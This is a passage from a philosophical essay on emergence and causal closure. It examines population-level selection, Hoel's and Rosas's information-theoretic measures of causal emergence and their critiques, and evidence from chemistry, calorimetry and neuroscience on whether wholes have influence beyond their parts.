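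Roberta Millstein argues that selection is a causal process in populations, in which heritable differences in the ability to survive and reproduce cause differences in reproductive success. If all the mice in a population are equally well camouflaged, there is no selection for camouflage, however good it is. The cause is the variation among the mice, which is a property of the population and not of any single mouse.

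Haug defends a view like Millstein's by separating two things that people call populations. One is any collection for which a statistician can calculate an average, such as moths in England together with moths in Australia. The other is a biological population, whose members compete, mate and face the same dangers. Water molecules scattered across the solar system could have the same average energy of motion as the molecules in a glass of water, but only the water in the glass could warm someone's hand. The mice at Pinacate are like the water in the glass because they share the same rock and the same predators. Variation in their camouflage can therefore have effects that the same amount of variation among unconnected mice would not have.

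This is a good answer to the claim that selection is only arithmetic, but it does not yet show that the variation is a cause in addition to the individual mice. Haug replies that the two do not compete, because the mice and their relations to the rock and the owls realize the variation. He compares this to the way being red is part of being scarlet. If a pigeon pecks at a scarlet circle because it is red, the red and the scarlet are not two separate causes of the peck.

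Experiments on population size also suggest that features of a population can be causes. Ken Reisman and Patrick Forber cite one in which Theodosius Dobzhansky and Olga Pavlovsky started some fruit fly populations with about 4,000 flies and others with only 20. After about a year and a half, the populations with few founders differed more from one another genetically. Changing the number of founders, a feature of the whole population, had changed the spread of outcomes. This is better evidence about drift (chance changes in gene frequency) than about selection, but one could test selection in the same way by changing how much the members of a population vary. Reisman and Forber say that such causes exist in addition to those that act on individuals. Haug objects to this wording because the population-level causes consist of the individuals and their circumstances.

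Fitness in the sense of a general ability to survive and reproduce is a poor candidate for a cause, because it includes speed, camouflage and resistance to disease, which work in quite different ways. Haug therefore identifies the cause as variation in this ability due to a particular trait in a particular environment. Suppose that the gene for dark fur also made mice slightly more sensitive to pain, and that this did not affect their survival. Sensitivity to pain would spread along with dark fur, but camouflage would be the cause of the change.

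Hazelwood, in *An Emerging Dilemma for Reciprocal Causation*, also treats selection as an emergent cause, though in a deliberately minimal sense. The ratio of green to purple beetles can change from 1:2 to 1:3 through many different sets of beetles. The individuals' eating, mating and dying make up the process of selection rather than cause it. Hazelwood infers that, contrary to what some biologists believe, selection and these activities cannot take turns as cause and effect. This matters for Campbell's loop because selection there consists of the termites' births and deaths, and of the differences in jaws that make those births and deaths more or less likely, rather than being an extra step between the deaths of some termites and the spread of the others' genes.

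Variation among whole organisms can therefore make a difference to what a population becomes, and over many generations this difference-making influence becomes historical. Campbell is right that even a complete description of the proteins in a termite's jaw does not explain why termites have those proteins. The explanation must include earlier termites and what their jaws did. But those termites were also made of molecules, and nothing in the argument suggests that the complete state of those molecules and their surroundings, under the ordinary laws and with the same chance mutations, would have led to jaws different from the ones termites have now.

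## Calculations that compare causal strength at two levels

If a swarm's quorum or a population's variation affects what happens next, we can ask how much, and whether it has more effect than the individual animals do. In 2013 the neuroscientists Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed a way to calculate this. They argued that the state of a whole is sometimes more strongly connected to what happens next than the exact state of its parts is, and called this causal emergence.

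### Effective information

Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, measures the strength of this connection with a quantity called effective information. We set a system to each of its possible states equally often, let it run for one step each time, and work out how much the starting state tells us about the next one. The formula is

EI = H(*E*) − H(*E* | *C*),

where *C* is the starting state and *E* is the state that follows. H(*E*) is our uncertainty about the next state if we don't know the starting state, and H(*E* | *C*) is the average uncertainty that remains once we do. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A switch that always turns its bulb on and off scores 1 bit. A dial with 256 settings, each of which gives a different brightness, scores 8 bits, because 2⁸ is 256.

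Chance lowers the score because it makes the next state harder to predict from the starting state. The score also falls when several starting states lead to the same next state, because it then matters less which of them we chose. Hoel calls this convergence "degeneracy".

Hoel's simplest example has four states. We could think of states 1, 2 and 3 as three teams of scouts that replace one another at random at the oak, and of state 4 as a team that always stays at the maple.

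| Starting state | Chance of 1 next | Chance of 2 next | Chance of 3 next | Chance of 4 next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If we set the four states equally often, the four next states are equally likely too, so H(*E*) is 2 bits. After state 4, the next state is certain. After any other state, three next states are equally likely, so the uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The average uncertainty over all four states is three quarters of this, or 1.19 bits, so the effective information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

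Now let *A* stand for "state 1, 2 or 3" and *B* for state 4. Each always leads to itself. If we set *A* and *B* equally often, the effective information is 1 bit. This is 0.19 bits higher than for the finer description, and Hoel counts the difference as causal emergence.

Hoel compares the coarser description to an error-correcting code. Suppose one person sends messages by setting the system's state and another reads them from the state that follows. If the sender uses all four states as symbols, the receiver will often mistake one of the first three for another. If the sender uses only *A* and *B*, each symbol encodes less of the message, but the receiver makes no mistakes. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that every communication channel has a capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry messages reliably. Hoel argues that a system also has a causal capacity,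 and that sometimes only a higher-level description uses all of it.

Causal emergence can occur without randomness. Another of Hoel's examples is a deterministic network of six AND gates, each of which switches on only if both of its inputs are on. Many of the network's 64 states lead to the same next state. The effective information is 2.43 bits for the complete state of the gates and 3 bits for the best grouping.

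### Different frequencies at the two levels

The computer scientist Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, objects that the gain depends on setting the states with different frequencies at the two levels. To set *A* and *B* equally often, we must choose one of states 1, 2 and 3 half the time and state 4 the other half. On Hoel's definition, we divide the first half evenly among the first three states, so the four states occur with frequencies 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2. Under those frequencies, H(*E*) is 1.79 bits and H(*E* | *C*) is 0.79 bits, so the complete state of the parts also scores 1 bit.

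The comparison also works in the other direction. If we set the four states equally often, *A* occurs three quarters of the time and the coarser description scores only 0.81 bits.

| Frequencies of states 1 to 4 | Score of the four states | Score of *A* and *B* |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The two levels have equal scores in each row. The emergence of 0.19 bits appears only if we compare the lower level's score from the first row with the higher level's score from the second.

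Aaronson's reasoning applies to every such system. Anyone who knows the complete state of the parts can work out the state of the whole, so as long as the frequencies match, the state of the whole never contains more information about the future than the state of the parts. Hoel's comparison with communication supports this conclusion. The four-state system's capacity of 1 bit is a property of the four-state table itself. Thinking in terms of *A* and *B* helps us find the frequencies that use this capacity but does not increase it.

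Hoel replies that natural causes may put a system into its states with frequencies that suit a higher-level description. For instance, the weather or a predator might put a swarm into *A* and *B* equally often. That is possible, but the four underlying states would then occur with matching frequencies, and we would learn at least as much about the next state from knowing the underlying state as from knowing only whether the swarm was in *A* or *B*.

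Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, criticise another use of averages. Setting *A* means setting state 1, 2 or 3, and Hoel defines its effect as the average of their effects. If those effects differ, the effect of *A* depends on an arbitrary choice of weights. Eberhardt and Lee compare this to total cholesterol, which combines two kinds of particle that may have opposite effects on heart disease. Raising a patient's total cholesterol might do harm or good, depending on which kind increased. In one of Hoel's eight-state examples, the calculation merges seven states with different effects. The first never leads to the sixth or seventh, while the fourth leads to them with probabilities of 1/7 and 2/7. But all seven lead only to states within the group, so merging them loses nothing if we only want to know which group comes next. The objection is stronger when the merged states lead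 to different groups, as with cholesterol.

### What Causal Emergence 2.0 changes

In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) accepts that a theory of emergence should not depend on equal frequencies, and bases the new version on two familiar ideas, sufficiency and necessity. A cause is sufficient to the extent that its effect follows when it occurs, and necessary to the extent that the effect doesn't occur without it. In the four-state system, state 2 follows state 1 a third of the time, so the sufficiency of state 1 for state 2 is 1/3. If we set the other three states equally often, state 2 follows 2/9 of the time, so the necessity of state 1 for state 2 is 7/9. For *A* as a cause of *A*, both values are 1.

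Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, examined more than a dozen measures of causal strength from philosophy, psychology and statistics, and found that they all combine sufficiency and necessity in some way. Higher levels could score better than lower ones on all of these measures, and with several ways of choosing how often each state occurs. The one exception was overall effective information when the states occurred with their observed frequencies, which is the case Aaronson's argument covers.

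The score in the new theory is

[H(*E*) − H(*E* | *C*)] / log₂ *n*,

where *n* is the number of states at the level in question. This is the old quantity divided by the largest value it could have at that level. Hoel still recommends equal frequencies, because otherwise we could not measure how strongly a light switch controls a bulb without first counting the atoms in each. But the theory can find emergence without them.

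Hoel demonstrates this with eight states in two groups of four. Each state is equally likely to lead to any of the four in its own group. Setting the eight states equally often also sets the two groups equally often, so the frequencies match. The effective information is 1 bit at both levels, so there is no emergence under the old theory. In the new theory, the eight states score 1/3, because 1 bit is a third of the possible 3 bits, while the two groups score 1. Similarly, with the frequencies 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2, the four-state system scores 0.5 for the four states and 1 for *A* and *B*.

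This answers the objection about frequencies, but it also changes what the score means. In both examples, the state of the whole carries exactly as much information about the future as the complete state of the parts. The whole scores higher only because we divide by a smaller number. A high score therefore means that a description includes few distinctions that make no difference to what happens next. It is useful to know that this is true of a swarm's quorum, but a whole can have a more economical description than its parts without doing more than they do.

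In the first version of the theory, a whole with a higher score could exclude its parts as causes, which reversed Kim's exclusion principle. Hoel now moves from the finest description to coarser ones and credits each step with any increase in the score, so no single level wins. The score of one eight-state system rises from 0.66 to 1 once four states with identical effects have been merged. Hoel also discards any grouping that fails to match the behaviour of the underlying states over the next five time steps. This deals with the cholesterol problem, because a grouping whose members led to different groups would usually fail the test.

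Hoel says that each level with a gain contributes additional causal power. If this meant an additional effect on the system, the combined levels should let us predict something that the finest description does not, and they don't.

### Why emergence needs chance or convergence

In a system that cycles through four states, 1 leads to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4 and 4 back to 1. Every transition is certain, and no two states lead to the same next state. The effective information is 2 bits, the most that four states allow, so the score in the new theory is 1. If we group 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, the two groups always alternate and also score 1. If we group 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, the system is equally likely to stay in its group or leave it, and the score falls to 0. No grouping can do better than the original states, because they already have the maximum score.

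The same is true of any deterministic system without common causes, Hoel's term for different states that lead to the same next state. An isolated system that obeys classical mechanics is one example, because its complete state at one time fixes both its later and its earlier states. If a swarm, the tree and the air around them formed such a system, a complete description of it would allow no causal emergence, but a description of the bees alone might allow plenty, because gusts of wind would make their behaviour look partly random.

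Hoel answers that such a complete and closed description would have to cover the entire universe, leaving nobody outside to intervene and therefore no causation to measure. Hoel considers it an open question for physics whether a complete description would leave any uncertainty. This is a reasonable defence of using the theory on ordinary scientific models, which always leave something out. But emergence that disappears when we include the wind depends on what we left out, so it cannot show that the swarm has influence beyond the complete state of the bees and their surroundings. If nature involves real chance, the finest description would no longer have a perfect score, but the state of the whole still would not improve on its predictions.

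### Comparing every possible level

There are usually many ways to group a system's states. Jansma and Hoel (2025) note in *Engineering Emergence* that a system of just eight states has 4,140 possible groupings. They extend the new theory to all possible groupings of a system. They compare each grouping with every finer grouping it could have come from, and credit it only with the causal strength it adds beyond the strongest of these.

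Most ways of grouping a system's states add nothing to its score for causal strength. One six-state system scores 0.63 with its states ungrouped. Grouping them into three suitable pairs raises the score to 0.84, but a different division into three groups lowers it to 0.13. Another system has five states: one that it leaves and never re-enters, two that form a cycle, and two that it never leaves. Only 5 of the 52 possible descriptions of this system add to the score, and the obvious division into these three kinds of state adds the most.

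Jansma and Hoel call a system top-heavy if most of the gains come from very coarse descriptions and bottom-heavy if they come from fine ones. They also design systems in which exactly one coarser description adds anything. The method recovers this built-in structure, which is useful evidence that it finds structure that is really there. To build these systems, they choose the probabilities that each lowest-level state will lead to each of the others. The whole's score follows from those probabilities, so they never have to add anything to the whole.

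### The whole compared with its parts one by one

Fernando Rosas and colleagues proposed a rival approach in 2020. Instead of comparing two descriptions of the complete system, they ask whether the whole predicts the future better than its parts do singly. Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, state the test for what the theory calls downward causation. Let *V* be a feature of the whole, *X*₁ to *X*ₙ the present states of its parts, and *X*ᵢ′ the next state of one part. I(*V*; *X*ᵢ′) is the mutual information between *V* and *X*ᵢ′, meaning the number of bits that *V* tells us about *X*ᵢ′. There is downward causation if, for at least one part,

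I(*V*; *X*ᵢ′) − Σⱼ I(*X*ⱼ; *X*ᵢ′) > 0.

Two lamps are enough for an example. At each step, a coin toss decides whether the second lamp will be on next. The first lamp will be on next if exactly one of the two lamps is on now, a rule known as exclusive-or.

| First lamp now | Second lamp now | Exactly one on? | First lamp next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | No | Off |
| Off | On | Yes | On |
| On | Off | Yes | On |
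| On | On | No | Off |

If we know only that the first lamp is on, it is equally likely to be on or off at the next step. Knowing only the second lamp's state doesn't help either, so each lamp on its own gives 0 bits of information about the first lamp's next state. The pair's parity, meaning whether exactly one lamp is on, gives 1 bit. The difference is 1 bit, so the pair passes the test for downward causation.

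But the two lamps together also give 1 bit, because anyone who knows the state of each can work out whether exactly one is on. The measure detects what information theorists call synergy, information that several sources provide jointly but not separately. It is good for showing that we cannot study parts only in isolation, but it does not compare the whole with the complete state of its parts. In the lamp example, the whole has no advantage on that comparison.

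Hoel's method gives a different result for these lamps. Their complete state has 1 bit of effective information. If we group their four states by whether exactly one lamp is on, the value is 0, because the coin toss makes this feature random at the next step. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, accept that such measures can rank the same system differently. They treat emergence as relative to a chosen grouping and a chosen property, such as effective information. If they are right, a positive result on one measure is not evidence of emergence in general.

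### Better estimates for flocks and schools

Rosas and colleagues use a second measure, Ψ, to test how well the whole predicts its own future:

Ψ = I(*V*; *V*′) − Σⱼ I(*X*ⱼ; *V*′).

They count a positive Ψ as causal emergence. But parts often carry the same information, and the formula subtracts it once for each part. Suppose each of ten fish provides the same bit about where the centre of the school will go next, and the centre's present position provides that bit too. Then Ψ is 1 − 10 = −9, although the ten fish together provide only 1 bit. Sas and colleagues correct this by adding back the excess subtractions. Here the first correction adds 9 bits and brings Ψ to 0. Further corrections deal with information that smaller groups of parts share.

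They first tried the corrected measure on a computer model of ten birds, in which each bird is drawn towards the flock's centre, avoids its nearest neighbour and aligns its direction with nearby birds. They ran 20 simulations at each of three strengths of avoidance. When the birds did not avoid one another, they circled in a tight formation, and the first correction raised the average Ψ from −1.39 to 0.66. With moderate avoidance, it raised the average from 0.63 to 0.78.

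They then used recordings of six groups of ten ayu, a Japanese river fish, swimming in a tank. The first correction raised the average Ψ from about 0 to 0.98, but the score for downward causation stayed negative, at −1.28 before correction and −1.10 after. In this theory, a positive score is sufficient but not necessary for downward causation, so a negative score does not rule it out. Still, the theory's test did not detect downward causation in a school of fish, which many people would regard as an obvious case of it.

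A positive score is easier to interpret for the simulated birds, because programmers wrote all the rules. The program calculates the flock's centre from the birds' positions and uses it to move each bird. The flock has no influence beyond what these positions and rules imply, yet Ψ is positive. A positive Ψ in real animals therefore cannot be evidence that the whole has extra influence in the strong sense.

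### Prediction without causal influence

A good predictor isn't necessarily a cause. In *a primer on causal emergence*, Hoel gives the example that swimwear sales in June could predict air conditioner sales in July, though buying swimwear doesn't make people buy air conditioners.

The lamps illustrate the same problem. Suppose someone films the two lamps for an hour, then uses the film to control two new lamps so that they go on and off exactly as the originals did. The data from the two pairs are identical, so both get a score of 1 bit for downward causation. But switching the second lamp by hand would change what the first lamp did next only in the original pair, because the film controls both of the new lamps. The score therefore can't distinguish lamps that influence each other from lamps that don't.

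Sas and colleagues acknowledge that their measures capture statistical dependence, not causal mechanisms. An older measure by the neuroscientist Anil Seth has the same limitation. According to *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), Seth found in 2008 that the centre of a simulated flock could help predict each bird's movement, but his statistical test does not establish causation.

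Effective information is less open to this criticism, because we calculate it from what would happen if we set the system to each state. But the calculation depends on having the right table of transitions. Yuan and colleagues point out that setting the states is a mathematical operation that requires no experiment. If we estimated the table by watching the copied lamps, we would wrongly conclude that the second lamp affects the first, and the effective information would also be wrong.

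Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, criticise both approaches for treating information as causation and for not identifying a higher-level cause that someone could change independently of its base. The first criticism is correct, but Weslake rejected the requirement of independent change as unreasonable, and difference-making influence does not need it.

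### Which senses of influence the scores can support

Hoel wrote in 2016 that higher levels can have "causal influence above and beyond the microscale". In the same paper, the lowest level fixes every higher-level model, so this does not seem to mean extra influence in the strong sense. Rosas and colleagues similarly define a higher-level feature so that, once we know the present state of all the parts, knowing the state of the whole doesn't help us predict the parts' next state. Calculations that start from these assumptions can't provide evidence that a whole has extra influence in the strong sense.

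These scores also cannot rule out extra influence in the strong sense. If a living brain obeyed one of Broad's special laws, a scientist who measured how its states follow one another would record that law's effects in the lowest-level table along with everything else. Detecting the law would require comparing that table with the laws that hold elsewhere, which neither Hoel nor Rosas and colleagues do.

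Hoel's four-state table does bear on difference-making influence. If experiments had produced it, they would have shown that replacing *A* with *B* changes what happens next, and that replacing state 1 with state 2 does not. A higher score for *A* and *B* in the new theory reflects this. Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, argues that effective information supports only an epistemic kind of emergence, which concerns our knowledge of a system. This seems right about the gain in bits, which depends on the frequencies we choose. But states 1, 2 and 3 have the same effects, and this is a fact about the system, not just about our knowledge of it.

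These calculations do not measure historical influence, because a table of transitions describes what follows from each state rather than how the system came to have those transitions. To find out whether past selection favoured a particular quorum rule, biologists would need evidence about earlier swarms and how well they survived.

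## Evidence from physics on whether the parts leave outcomes open

Testing whether a whole has extra influence in the strong sense would require comparing what its parts do with what the laws that hold elsewhere imply. For a swarm, we would have to record the complete state of the bees and their surroundings when the quorum forms, calculate what every molecule should do next, and look for molecules that do something else. Nobody can do this even for one bee, but scientists have compared theory with observation in small molecules, in nerve cells, and in the energy that whole animals take in and give off.

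A mismatch between general laws and how parts behave inside a whole would not be enough to show that the whole has extra influence, because the laws might be wrong. Classical physics gave the wrong values for the heat needed to warm some solids, and someone could have inferred that atoms obey special laws in a solid. Hilbert and Sartenaer's *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism* quotes the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who observed in 1952 that quantum theory explains the measured values from the properties of the parts. The laws of quantum theory also hold for atoms outside solids. Evidence of extra influence would have to be a mismatch that occurs only inside a certain kind of whole and that no better general law removes.

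### Special forces in chemistry and life

The philosopher Brian McLaughlin argued in 1992 that the British emergentists, from John Stuart Mill to Broad, believed in forces that particles exert only when arranged in certain ways, such as in a molecule or a living cell. He thinks this idea is false but involves no philosophical mistake. He also thinks quantum mechanics led to the movement's fall soon after Broad's 1925 book.

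Chemical bonds were among the emergentists' favourite examples of emergence. In 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London calculated roughly how two hydrogen atoms bond, using quantum mechanics and the ordinary electrical forces between two protons and two electrons. Physicists have since calculated and measured the energy needed to pull the atoms apart, and the two values agree to about one part in a billion. Any extra force that arose only in the hydrogen molecule would have to be too weak to show up in this comparison. Calculations for large molecules are much less exact.

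Hilbert and Sartenaer dispute McLaughlin's history. They found no text from the period that treats quantum mechanics as a serious threat to emergentism, and several that welcome it as support. Niels Bohr, one of the founders of quantum theory, wrote in 1933 that biology must take the existence of life as an elementary fact that nobody can explain. Hilbert and Sartenaer argue that philosophical criticism was what damaged emergentism. In 1926, Stephen Pepper argued that it must collapse into either materialism or dualism. But they do not contest McLaughlin's claim that the special forces don't exist. The evidence against a special force in hydrogen comes from the calculations and measurements, and doesn't depend on how readers in the 1930s interpreted quantum theory.

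The philosopher Robin Hendry thinks chemistry still provides a case of emergence. Ethanol and dimethyl ether both have two carbon atoms, six hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom. The atoms are joined differently, so ethanol boils at 78 °C and dimethyl ether at −24 °C. Yet the full quantum equation is the same for both molecules, since it includes only the nuclei, the electrons and the forces between them. To calculate ethanol's properties, chemists usually begin by specifying the arrangement of nuclei they want to study. Hendry infers that the physics of the parts does not supply a molecule's structure.

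One reply is that the same equation can have different solutions for different starting states, just as the laws of mechanics let a ball start anywhere on a slope. This is less convincing for a perfectly isolated molecule, because the lowest-energy solution of the full equation lacks the definite shape that chemists draw. Alexander Franklin and Vanessa Seifert argue that this is the familiar problem of why quantum systems have definite properties when we measure them, not one specific to molecules. Hendry's argument is about what chemists can derive, and he has not found a molecule whose nuclei move differently than quantum mechanics implies.

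The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007) summarises the philosopher David Papineau's historical case for closure in living things. Early followers of Newton accepted vital and mental forces alongside gravity and magnetism. After physicists adopted the conservation of energy in the mid-nineteenth century, they could still accept such forces, but only if they obeyed strict laws, since a force that arose spontaneously might create energy. In the twentieth century, detailed research on nerve cells found no effects that required forces unknown outside living bodies. Papineau also argues, according to Gibb's *Physical Determinability*, that forces that seem special generally turn out to come from a few basic ones.

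Studies of nerve cells are strong evidence against a large vital force, because physiologists would probably have noticed one. They are weaker evidence against a law that applies only when an intact brain makes a choice, because many of the most precise measurements come from cells removed from the animal, where such a law would not apply.

### The energy of living animals and people

Physiologists can study an intact animal if they measure only its energy, as Max Rubner did with dogs in experiments published in 1894. He first worked out how much energy a dog gets from its food. According to Lusk's *The Elements of the Science of Nutrition*, 100 grams of dried muscle release 534.5 kilocalories when burned, but the dog loses 129.8 of these in its urine and faeces. After small corrections, about 400 remain for the body to use. Rubner then kept a dog in a chamber that measured its heat. From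 what the dog excreted and breathed out, he calculated how much protein and fat it had used and how much heat this should have produced.

| Food | Days | Heat calculated (kcal) | Heat measured (kcal) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1,296.3 | 1,305.2 | +0.7% |
| None | 2 | 1,091.2 | 1,056.6 | −3.2% |
| Fat | 5 | 1,510.1 | 1,498.3 | −0.8% |
| Meat and fat | 8 | 2,492.4 | 2,488.0 | −0.2% |
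| Meat and fat | 12 | 3,985.4 | 3,958.4 | −0.7% |
| Meat | 6 | 2,249.8 | 2,276.9 | +1.2% |
| Meat | 7 | 4,780.8 | 4,769.3 | −0.2% |

Over all 45 days, these figures total 17,406 kilocalories calculated and 17,353 measured, a difference of 0.3%. *A text-book of physiological chemistry* reports agreement within 0.47%.

Wilbur Atwater and Francis Benedict used a larger chamber to study people. Sherman, in *Chemistry of Food and Nutrition*, describes it as a copper box about 7 feet long, 4 feet wide and 6½ feet high, with a folding bed, a chair and a table. Cold water running through a pipe near the ceiling carried heat away. Someone checked the temperature of the walls every four minutes, day and night, and corrected any flow of heat through them.

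Atwater and Benedict's *An Experimental Inquiry Regarding the Nutritive Value of Alcohol* mainly investigated whether the body can use alcohol as fuel. Three men took turns living in the chamber for days at a time, and in some experiments each drank as much alcohol a day as there is in a bottle of claret. In other experiments they pedalled a stationary bicycle that powered a lamp, so that their work also ended up as heat. When the researchers tested the chamber with an electric heater, it recorded 100.01% of the heat supplied.

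In one experiment, a man's calculated heat output was 2,357 kilocalories a day, and the chamber measured 2,362. In a two-day experiment with another man, however, the measured heat was about 5% higher than calculated. Atwater and Benedict still considered the overall agreement good enough to show, for practical purposes, that energy is conserved in the living body.

### What an energy balance would miss

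These experiments make it very unlikely that living bodies create much energy. But an effect on a choice could involve very little energy. A sodium channel in a nerve cell opens when about 12 elementary charges move through a voltage of roughly a tenth of a volt, which takes about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. The 5-kilocalorie difference between 2,357 and 2,362 could open about 10²³ such channels.

Even a perfect energy balance would not rule out a special force that stored energy and gave it back, as a spring does. Papineau thinks people once had something like this in mind when they talked about "nervous energy". An energy balance also would not rule out a force that changed only the direction of particles' motion. A steady magnetic field bends an electron's path without changing its energy, because the force always acts at right angles to the motion. If the state of a brain could deflect ions in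 this way, the brain might make a different choice while producing the same amount of heat. The ions would have to exchange momentum with something, but a calorimeter does not measure momentum.

Gibb objects more generally that the conservation laws, even if there is no non-physical energy, imply closure only if nothing can redistribute energy without supplying any. Broad suggested that mental events do redistribute energy in this way, by prompting transfers between physical events without transferring any themselves. Gibb also rejects a second assumption of the argument from conservation to closure, that something non-physical could affect a physical system only by changing or redistributing its energy or momentum. In Gibb's view, a mental event can make a bodily movement possible by preventing something that would have blocked it.

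These proposals show that conservation of energy does not entail closure, but they aren't evidence against closure. If the same physical state would have led to no movement without the mental event, then something in the body moved differently from how the ordinary laws imply, and in principle we could detect this by following the molecules. E. J. Lowe suggested that a mental event explains why many separate chains of neural events converge on one movement, but doesn't act on any of those events, so it would leave no such trace. But if every neuron still does what its physical causes imply, the mind has no extra influence in the strong sense.

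### Whether the setting is something extra

In *The Causal Closure of Physics in Real World Contexts*, Ellis (2020) argues that microscopic physics isn't causally closed in any realistic setting. One argument concerns symmetry. The basic laws favour no direction in space, but the atoms of a crystal line up in particular directions. Ellis concludes that nobody could derive the crystal's behaviour from the laws of its parts alone, and that only the lower and higher levels together are causally complete.

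The direction a crystal points depends on the liquid in which it formed and on whatever disturbed that liquid. The laws of physics alone do not fix this direction, just as they do not fix the angle of Galileo's slope, but the liquid and whatever disturbed it are part of the complete physical state.

In an exchange that Ellis (2020) published in *Physics, Determinism, and the Brain*, the physicist Carlo Rovelli replied with an example of chess players on two planets. Everything looks the same on both, but the rules differ slightly, so that players on only one planet may castle after moving the king. The rules seem to be a high-level cause of what the players do, but the players remember different rules, so their synapses must differ too. In Rovelli's view, a difference in setting always comes with a difference in the microscopic state.

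Ellis accepts this for short periods in which the structure of the brain stays the same. Over longer periods, he argues, the brain's earlier state does not determine its later one, because learning changes the connections between neurons and new information keeps arriving from outside. He is right about the new information, but this does not count against Rovelli, who had already said that the physical state must include everything outside the person that matters. Learning does not seem to help Ellis either, because connections change through molecular processes. Physical laws also apply when the structure is changing, although a fixed structure makes the calculation easier.

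Ellis also agrees with Rovelli that the setting does not change the basic laws. This makes it doubtful that Ellis is defending extra influence in the strong sense, even though he denies that physics determines what brains do. Rovelli argues that if the microscopic state and the laws were not enough to account for what happens, physicists would have found cases where the laws fail. They have found none within the range of energies and sizes where they trust these laws. This is good evidence for closure, though nobody has checked the laws molecule by molecule in a brain making a choice.

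The physicist Sean Carroll argues in a 2011 blog post, *Downward Causation*, that a theory of atoms and forces already has as many equations as unknowns, so adding influences from a higher level would give the system too many conditions to satisfy. This is a good reason not to add such influences while keeping the existing equations. But someone who believes brains follow special laws thinks the existing equations are wrong for brains and would replace them.

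### When physics fixes only chances

If quantum mechanics leaves some outcomes open, perhaps a brain or a swarm can settle them without violating any law. Rovelli asked whether Ellis meant that wholes select quantum outcomes over and above the quantum probabilities. Ellis objected that statistics do not explain particular events, such as the words in Rovelli's emails. But if nothing in physics explains why one outcome occurred rather than another, it does not follow that the whole explains it.

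Quantum chance does not by itself allow a whole to have influence beyond that of its parts, because the whole would still have to change the probabilities that physics fixes (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Supervenience can also allow for chance. *What is Stochastic Supervenience?* (Zhang, 2025) develops the idea that a lower-level state may fix only the probabilities of higher-level states, and quotes Kim's view that these probabilities would have to come from lower-level laws.

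Suppose that physics gives an animal a 50% chance of turning left. If the whole animal raises this chance to 51%, closure is false. If the chance stays at 50% whatever the state of the whole, the whole adds nothing to it. Closure would also be false if the whole coordinated its parts without changing the chances for each one. For example, suppose that physics gives each of two neurons an independent 50% chance of firing, but the whole makes them fire only together. Each neuron would still fire half the time, but both would fire in half of the trials instead of the quarter that physics predicts.

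The whole might also settle each outcome without changing any frequency or correlation that physics implies. Nobody could then distinguish its decisions from chance. The animal's thirst is part of its complete state, so physics would already imply how often it turns left when it is thirsty and the water is on the left, and the whole could not change that frequency.

We can calculate how many trials it would take to detect a shift from 50% to 51%. Particle physicists usually claim a discovery only if a result is at least five standard errors from what they would otherwise expect. When the chance is 50%, the standard error of the observed share in *n* trials is 0.5/√*n*. We therefore need

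5 × 0.5/√*n* = 0.01,

which gives *n* = 250² = 62,500. In that many trials, we would expect 31,250 left turns if the chance was 50% and 31,875 if it was 51%. The difference of 625 is five times the standard error of 125 turns.

Even with 62,500 trials, about half of such experiments would fall short of five standard errors by chance. Reaching that threshold 95% of the time would take about 110,000 trials. Detecting a shift to 50.1% at five standard errors would take 6.25 million trials, but detecting the invented swarm's new power, which raised the oak's chance from 80% to 95%, would take only about 180.

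It would be even harder to know that the chance should have been 50%. If researchers estimated the chance by watching the same kind of animal make the same choice, their estimate would already include any extra influence. They would have to calculate the chance from the physical laws that hold elsewhere, with an error well below one percentage point, and nobody can do this for an animal's choice. Experiments have therefore not ruled out small shifts of this kind in brains. The case against such shifts rests on the success of the same laws in simpler systems.

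### Mitchell and Sapolsky on open outcomes

Two neuroscientists who published books on free will in 2023 disagree about what chance and emergence make possible. In *Free Agents*, Kevin Mitchell argues that the present physical state and the laws of physics do not fix a single future. He thinks that because a living creature's parts leave several outcomes open, its organisation can help settle which one happens. Evolution and learning have shaped this organisation so that patterns of neural activity mean something to the creature and guide its behaviour. Mitchell also thinks that organisms use noise in their nervous systems, for instance to generate new options, from which they then select.

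In *Determined*, Robert Sapolsky accepts that simple parts can produce complicated and surprising wholes, as ants do when they form a colony. But he denies that a neuron stops being subject to its ordinary causes when it is part of a large network. He doubts that quantum events in the brain are large enough to affect behaviour, and says that if they were, they would make behaviour random, not free. He challenges believers in free will to find a neuron, or a brain, that produces behaviour independently of its biological history.

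Mitchell is right that noise can help an organism choose. A brain that hesitates between two equally good options may need a small random push, which its organisation may then turn into a coherent action. But that organisation is part of the complete state of the neurons. If noise gives an animal ten options and its neurons reject nine of them by ordinary electrochemistry, the physical chance of each outcome already reflects this filtering. The organism would have extra influence in the strong sense only if its organisation changed those chances, and Mitchell does not claim that it breaks the laws of physics. His account better supports difference-making influence, because a creature with different goals would have filtered the same noise differently.

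Sapolsky's point about neurons in a network is the same as the argument from physiology, and the evidence supports it to the same extent. But his challenge is too demanding as a test for extra influence. A whole that obeyed one of Broad's special laws could have a complete biological history, and its present state could still make its neurons do something the ordinary laws did not imply.

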